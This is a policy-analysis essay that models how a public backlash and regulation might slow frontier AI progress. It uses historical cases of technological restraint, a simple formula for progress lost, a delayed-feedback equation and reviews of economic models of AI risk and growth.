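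The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas has a much longer list of technologies that may have been held back. It includes weather weapons, an early Soviet internet, and most of the 31–38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began (*Paths Untaken*, Verfassungsblog, 2022). Maas has put the total at about 160 candidates, many of which he had yet to analyse. Even 160 confirmed cases would not give a success rate, because we would also need to know how many serious attempts failed. The rate would be 50% if there were 320 attempts in total, but 1% if there were 16,000.

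Maas argues that we are more likely to underestimate restraint, because weapons that states built are better known than those they abandoned. People may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. This is a fair warning about the virus rules, whose deterrent effect nobody can measure. But the argument can be taken too far, since a technology that nobody built may really have been useless. Some of his explanations are also doubtful. He attributes the early decline of electric cars to an association between petrol engines and masculinity, but the limits of early batteries probably mattered more. *No True Scotland* defends counting a wide range of historical cases, including premodern ones. Such cases can show that more than one path was possible, but they are weak evidence about companies with billions to invest.

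Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that societies often slow valuable technologies for safety or ethical reasons. She points out that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year. Her examples include both restrictions on research, like this one, and opposition to the use of existing methods, such as fracking. She also notes that Alexander Fleming saw mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. To Grace, this suggests that economic pressure is weaker than people think. It also shows that a field can stand still for a decade without any backlash, so a slowdown in any of the cases here may have had other causes.

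Only the stem cell estimate compares research in a restricted field with research in a similar unrestricted one. For nuclear power, drugs and GM crops, some of the decline would probably have happened anyway.

Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* draws the opposite lesson from a different selection of cases. It begins with a Venetian monk who asked the Doge in the 1470s to act against printing, and notes that active Luddites never exceeded the low thousands in an industry of up to a million workers. This selection has its own bias, since these technologies are famous partly because they succeeded. Its test is whether workers have ever blocked a technology entirely and for good. A movement that delayed frontier research by three years would fail that test but still matter a great deal to a forecast.

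### Where AI resembles the earlier cases

Frontier AI resembles the biological research in that a few developers do most of the leading work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that most of this work takes place in the United States, so a short national pause could have a large effect. But Berg and his colleagues needed to stop only two kinds of experiment. The agreement proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have to restrict far more, because better algorithms can improve AI without more training compute. It would also ban research into more efficient AI chips. Developers are unlikely to accept such a broad halt voluntarily.

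AI's reliance on large sites makes it more like nuclear power. AI Impacts expected the lessons of nuclear power to carry over better if powerful AI needed big facilities and equipment that officials could track, and today's largest training runs do. *The Closing Window* (2026) builds on this by proposing to move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres and track the production of new chips. But AI training is harder to recognise than a reactor, because a data centre that trains a model can look much like one that updates a search engine.

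Software is also far easier to move than a reactor. Someone can copy a finished model or a better training method to another country in hours. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) predicts that limits on training will become harder to enforce as better software makes it cheaper. The advantage of large sites may therefore shrink during a long halt. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a two-year mutual pause and finds that the time a follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months to about six, even if everyone complies. The 12 months is an assumption, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

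Like drug companies, AI developers can keep much of the value they create, and like seed companies, they depend on buyers. Private funding protects them from the loss of grants that set back stem cell research, but it exposes them to investors' fears. If a rule delayed sales, they would probably keep spending on research, as drug makers did after the 1962 law. AI research would suffer the kind of damage that crop science did in Europe only if large customers refused the product.

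Maas thought restraint had been easier when a technology had no profitable uses during its development, when a single institution owned it, or when the public disliked it. He judged all three weak or absent for AI in 2022. The first two still are, but polls from 2026 show much stronger public dislike of AI.

Rivalry between states doesn't always lead to a race, though it is often the main argument against restraint. In one of Grace's examples, two players can each build AI, and a player who builds loses 1 point. If either builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both lose 10 points. Otherwise, a player who builds alone takes 10 points from the other. Building alone is worth −1 on average, compared with 0 if neither builds. But if one player is building, the other can expect −6 from building too and −10 from holding back, so each player's best choice is to copy the other. With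 the same payoffs, both would build if the chance of disaster were below 45%, and neither would if it were above 90%.

Grace's payoffs are invented, but they show why governments' beliefs about the danger matter so much. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests once the expected harm from losing control of AI is high enough, and takes polls and international summits since 2023 as signs that this point may be closer than people assume. The Trump administration's view of AI as a race suggests that the American government, at least, has not reached that point. The terms of a moratorium would matter too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons that scholars draw from the failed Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. One lesson is that rivals are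 unlikely to accept a deal that preserves one country's lead.

Human genetic modification is the best counterexample to the claim that rival countries can't restrict a technology without a joint agreement. Many countries restrict genetic modification without one, even though Grace thinks the technology could make them more competitive, and China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies. But genetic modification would take decades to benefit a country, whereas an AI developer can use a new model within weeks.

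## Putting the feedback into a scenario with numbers

The past rules differed in how much research they covered, how deeply they cut it, how much of the work moved elsewhere and how long they lasted. A scenario writer can combine these differences in one formula for the progress that a rule costs:

progress lost = g × c × e × (1 − r) × D

Here g is yearly progress without the rule, c is the share of frontier research the rule covers, and e is the fraction by which the rule slows that research. r is the share of the lost work that continues elsewhere, and D is the rule's duration in years.

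### A worked example

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a convenient measure of progress. Epoch AI calculates it by combining each model's scores on at least four tests from a pool of more than three dozen. The units have no natural meaning. For scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A later Epoch AI analysis found a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models came out.

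Suppose that g is 15 points a year and that a rule covers 70% of frontier research, halves its speed and lasts a year, while 30% of the lost work moves elsewhere. All of these numbers except g are illustrative. The loss is 15 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 1, or about 3.7 points, which is about three months of progress. The delay in months doesn't depend on g, so a writer who needs only that figure can leave g out.

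The policy lag matters at least as much in this example. If the rule takes 18 months to come into force, capability rises by 22.5 points before then, more than the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. By the end of the year the rule is in force, the best systems are 33.8 points above their level at the focusing event, compared with 37.5 without the rule. Even the strictest rule would therefore come too late to prevent a danger that appears 20 points above today's level.

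People in the scenario might not agree that the rule had slowed anything. Epoch AI's trend projects 168.8 points for the next record-setting model in early December 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of 165.2 to 175.0. A loss of 3.7 points would put that model at the lower edge of the interval, where it could also land by chance even without the rule.

### Which inputs matter most

Doubling g, c, e or D doubles the loss, so the most important input is the one with the widest range of plausible values. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others as in the example. The ranges are illustrative, but both durations come from real cases. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, and the American limit on stem cell funding held research back for about six years.

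| Input | Value in the example | Range | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly progress, g | 15 | 8 to 20 | 2.0 to 4.9 |
| Share covered, c | 0.7 | 0.3 to 1 | 1.6 to 5.3 |
| Depth of the cut, e | 0.5 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.7 to 7.4 |
| Share relocated, r | 0.3 | 0.9 to 0 | 0.5 to 5.3 |
| Duration, D | 1 year | 11 days to 6 years | 0.1 to 22 |

Duration has by far the largest effect, but the 22-point estimate is probably too high, because researchers find more substitutes the longer a rule lasts. If the share of work that relocates rose steadily from zero to 100% over six years, the six-year rule would cause a loss of about 16 points, more than half of it in the first two years.

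The other inputs also depend on one another. A rule that covers nearly all research needs support from more people than a narrow one, and those people may agree only to a small cut. A scenario with high values for c, e and D therefore needs an event or coalition strong enough to explain all three.

### When the response comes late

The formula describes one rule, but rules change capability, which changes public opinion, which can change the rules again. A simple equation shows what a delay does to this feedback:

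x′(t) = −k · x(t − τ)

Here x is how many points capability is above the path the public will tolerate, and x′ is the yearly change in that gap. The policy lag is τ, and k is the strength of the response. With k = 0.6 and a lag of 18 months, the gap shrinks each year by 60% of its size 18 months earlier.

Without a delay, the restraint would weaken as the gap shrank, and capability would settle onto the tolerated path. With a delay, the current rules are based on an old gap. They keep holding research back after the gap has closed, so capability drops below the path. Legislators then loosen the rules, but they do this too late as well.

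Whether the correction overshoots depends only on k multiplied by τ. In a smooth correction, the gap shrinks at a constant proportional rate, s, per year. The rules respond to the gap as it was τ years earlier, when it was larger by a factor of e^(sτ), so s must equal k × e^(sτ). (Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not the depth of the cut.) A faster decline makes the old gap larger relative to the present one, which speeds up the decline further. The equation therefore has a solution only if kτ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. If a stronger response or a longer delay pushes kτ above that, the correction overshoots.

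The overshoots die out if kτ is below π/2, or about 1.57. At exactly π/2, the gap swings back and forth forever in a cycle four times as long as the delay. The response is then a quarter of a cycle late, so restraint is strongest when the gap reaches zero and restraint is no longer needed. Above π/2, each swing is larger than the last.

The cases below assume an 18-month lag and a gap that has been 10 points for the previous 18 months. All values are illustrative.

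| k | kτ | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | Shrinks to 4.5 points after three years and 1.7 after six, without overshooting |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | Capability is 4 points below the path after about three years, then 1.5 above it after about seven |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | Capability is 13 points below the path after about two years, then almost 16 above it after about five |

When the lag is shorter, the response can be stronger without overshooting. With a lag of 18 months, the correction overshoots once k exceeds about 0.25, but with a lag of three months, it doesn't overshoot until k exceeds about 1.5. A regulator that already has the necessary powers could therefore act forcefully with less risk of overshooting than a legislature that has to start from scratch.

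A weak response is smooth but may never close the gap. The equation leaves out that developers keep advancing faster than the public wants, which is why the gap opened. If capability would rise by 15 points a year without rules and the public tolerates 10, the equation becomes x′(t) = 5 − k · x(t − τ). The limits on kτ stay the same, but the gap now settles at 5/k instead of zero. That is 25 points when k is 0.2, and about 8 when k is 0.6.

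The equation also allows impossible outcomes. In the last row of the table, the gap first shrinks by 12 points a year. If the tolerated path rises by only 10 points a year, capability would have to fall, but a ban doesn't erase what researchers know. Progress after a repeal is also limited by what is technically possible. These two limits would stop the swings from growing forever.

Public reactions are less regular than in the equation. People respond to harms they notice, not to an index, a single accident can change k overnight, and attention fades. Rules also tend to loosen more slowly than they tighten. American nuclear regulators sent out new requirements within months of Three Mile Island, but Congress took 45 years to pass the 2024 law that sped up licensing. None of the past backlashes followed a regular cycle, so a writer can use the equation to anticipate the effects of delay,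 but not to set dates.

### Effects in the other direction

Developers can regain some of the lost progress after a pause. They can't store unused computing time, but new chips keep arriving during the pause, and researchers keep having ideas. The first training run after the pause can be much larger than the last one before the pause. If half of all progress came from larger runs and a developer regained that half completely, the loss in the first example would fall from 3.7 points to 1.8. If it did so within three months, progress in those months would be about 50% faster than normal, which could alarm the public again.

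OpenAI stayed at the frontier despite its pauses in 2026. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than seven weeks after it resumed training (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names Astra as one of the two models at the top of the ECI. OpenAI might have had a better model by then without the pauses, but the launch suggests that short pauses have little lasting effect.

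Competitors outside the rule limit the loss, because the frontier depends on whichever developer is ahead. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3. Epoch AI's trend had passed that level in February, so Kimi K3 was about five months behind. If all American developers stopped and Moonshot advanced at their previous pace, the world's best score would stand still for about five months and then rise again. A year-long American halt would leave the best score about 6 points lower than it would otherwise have been, even if it stopped American research completely. The loss would be larger if Moonshot found it harder to advance without American models to learn from, or if Amodei is right that the American lead is usually six to twelve months.

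A backlash can even lead to weaker rules, if Congress responds with a national law that overrides stricter state ones. Suppose that state rules cover 70% of frontier research and slow that portion by 10%, and that a federal law replaces them with rules that cover all frontier research but slow it by only 2%. If no research relocates, the yearly loss falls from about 1 point to 0.3. Research would speed up, even though politicians could truthfully say they had regulated AI nationally for the first time.

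Safety work can also narrow the gap by raising the path the public will tolerate. In another invented example, developers move 5% of their effort to safety, which lowers progress from 15 points a year to 14.25. People then tolerate 12 points a year instead of 10. With k = 0.6, the lasting gap shrinks from about 8 points to under 4. Capability still grows almost as fast as before, much as in the British "Augmented Growth" scenario, where more reliable systems win public trust. This works only if people notice the improvement and believe it.

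### Who responds in three economic models

Economists who study the trade-off between AI's benefits and dangers usually replace the public with a planner, an imaginary decision-maker who weighs the costs and benefits for everyone. The three best-known models differ in what the planner can do:

| Model | Who responds | How fast | What the response changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | A planner who learns about the danger; firms that consider only their own losses | Continuously, as the estimate of the danger changes | Which industries use the technology, and when |
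| Jones | A single planner | At once, in one decision | How long society uses AI, or whether it does |
| Aschenbrenner and Trammell | A planner who can give up consumption for safety | As society grows richer, under an optimal policy | Spending on safety |

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a new technology that may turn out to be disastrous. If a disaster comes, some industries that use the technology can't stop using it. Each year without a disaster makes the planner a little more confident that the technology is safe, so more industries adopt it. In the paper's numerical example, the initial chance of disaster is 20%, and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster lowers the chance to about 8%. Even so, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology lets the economy grow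 by 2.6% a year instead of 2%.

If growth is 3.8% instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. This happens because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology also does more harm when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the loss from waiting smaller relative to the very large future benefits. If the possible harm is small compared with what the technology produces, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

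Private firms adopt too early in this model because they ignore part of the harm to others. A tax set separately for each industry could correct this. A uniform tax can delay adoption but can't change the order in which industries adopt, which matters if the most dangerous uses are also the most profitable. For such cases, Acemoglu and Lensman consider a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-risk industries use the technology freely and makes the others wait until a set date.

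All of these policies act on deployment. The technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the planner decides, so a writer can use the model to help decide how quickly hospitals or banks should adopt AI, but not to estimate how much research is lost. The planner also learns at the same speed however many industries use the technology. Public anger does depend on how widely it is used, since people are more likely to object to a technology they meet at work or in their town.

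*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) asks how long society should use an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. In the model, society should continue until a year of life is worth 10 times a person's annual consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. Jones estimates that a year of life in the US is now worth about 6 times annual consumption, so using the AI is worthwhile at first. If the yearly risk were 2%, the limit would be 5 times annual consumption, and society should stop immediately.

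The time it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. Under logarithmic utility, a standard assumption, the planner uses the AI for 40 years and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold increase in consumption. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. In a second version of the model, which also assumes this faster loss of value, the highest acceptable one-time risk is 4.9%, but it rises to 29% if AI also halves the death rate through medical advances.

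These results suggest why one public might tolerate faster progress than another. A country that expects AI to cure cancer may accept faster progress than one that expects it mainly to produce cheaper software. Jones also finds that poorer people should be more willing to accept the risk, since extra consumption is worth more to them. But this assumes they share in the growth, and a worker who has lost a job to AI may not.

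Jones acknowledges that his model omits two options: the planner can't wait for the technology to become safer or spend money to make it safer. An online extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds the option of a pause. Its original code contained an error, and after a correction in August 2025, the best pause was longer than zero in some cases. Because the result depends so much on the details of the calculation, it is a weak basis for choosing D.

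*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024) argues that faster technological development usually lowers the chance of a catastrophe ever occurring, because society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. Faster development also makes people richer. They then have more to lose and value extra consumption less, so an optimal policy spends more on safety. Under that policy, the yearly risk rises at first and later falls. If a dangerous stage had a 1% risk a year, for example, passing through it in five years instead of ten would cut the total risk from about 10% to 5%. That benefit would disappear if the faster pace doubled the yearly risk.

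In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) add that standing still is not safe if a risky technology already exists, so the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero. This is a good reason not to assume that every point of lost progress makes a scenario safer. But the argument depends on safety policy keeping up with the technology. If rules lag by a fixed 18 months, doubling progress from 15 to 30 points a year raises the capability gained before a rule takes effect from 22.5 points to 45. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that sufficiently extreme policy failures would reverse their result, and a long enough lag might be one.

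Rivalry is another weakness. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion, one participant objected that even rich countries may build dangerous technology because they fear conquest. The American and Chinese governments in the Centre for Future Generations' "Diplomacy" scenario behave this way when they refuse to stop internal AI development.

### Signs a scenario writer can watch

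Each input has some observable counterpart, though several need judgement:

| Input | Where to look | What points to a high value |
|---|---|---|
| g | The best ECI score now and a year ago | A rise of more than 15 points |
| c | The rule's definitions, and where leading developers work | Coverage of training and internal use at all the leading developers |
| e | Idle chips, postponed training runs, staff moved to other work | A halt to small experiments as well as the largest runs |
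| r | Scores of developers outside the rule, and new sites and hiring abroad | Outsiders only a few months behind |
| D | The expiry date and the conditions for ending the rule | A rule that lasts until someone passes another law |
| τ | Existing legal powers and bills already drafted | A need for a new law that the president opposes |
| k | The share of voters who put AI first, and cancelled contracts | Lost elections or lost customers |

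The ECI is a good guide to g, but it doesn't measure everything that makes people anxious about AI. Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none, not even the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard expected of an employee. If job displacement drives the backlash in a scenario, it would help to also look at scores on tests of practical work, which may improve at a different speed.

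Past record-setting models help estimate c. Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026. Ten came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. An American law on training that applied to these three companies would have covered all 13, so c could be close to 1. The example uses 0.7 to allow for exemptions and for research at smaller companies that later helps the leaders.

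In past cases, the lag has ranged from about three months for the American drug law, counted from the newspaper story, to more than six years for the strictest virus rules. The effect can also begin before the rule does. Gans (2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo which found that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law. If AI developers or their lenders start to cut back when a bill looks likely to pass, the scenario's slowdown should start then rather than when the law takes effect.

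A writer can estimate k from the other inputs, since no poll measures it directly. The rule in the first example reduces progress by 3.7 points a year. If it is a response to a gap of 10 points, k is about 0.37. With an 18-month lag, kτ is then about 0.55, so the correction overshoots and then settles. But the size of the gap is a guess, and the outcome depends on it. With a gap of 20 points, kτ is about 0.28 and the correction is smooth. With a gap of only 5 points, kτ is about 1.1 and the swings take years to die down.
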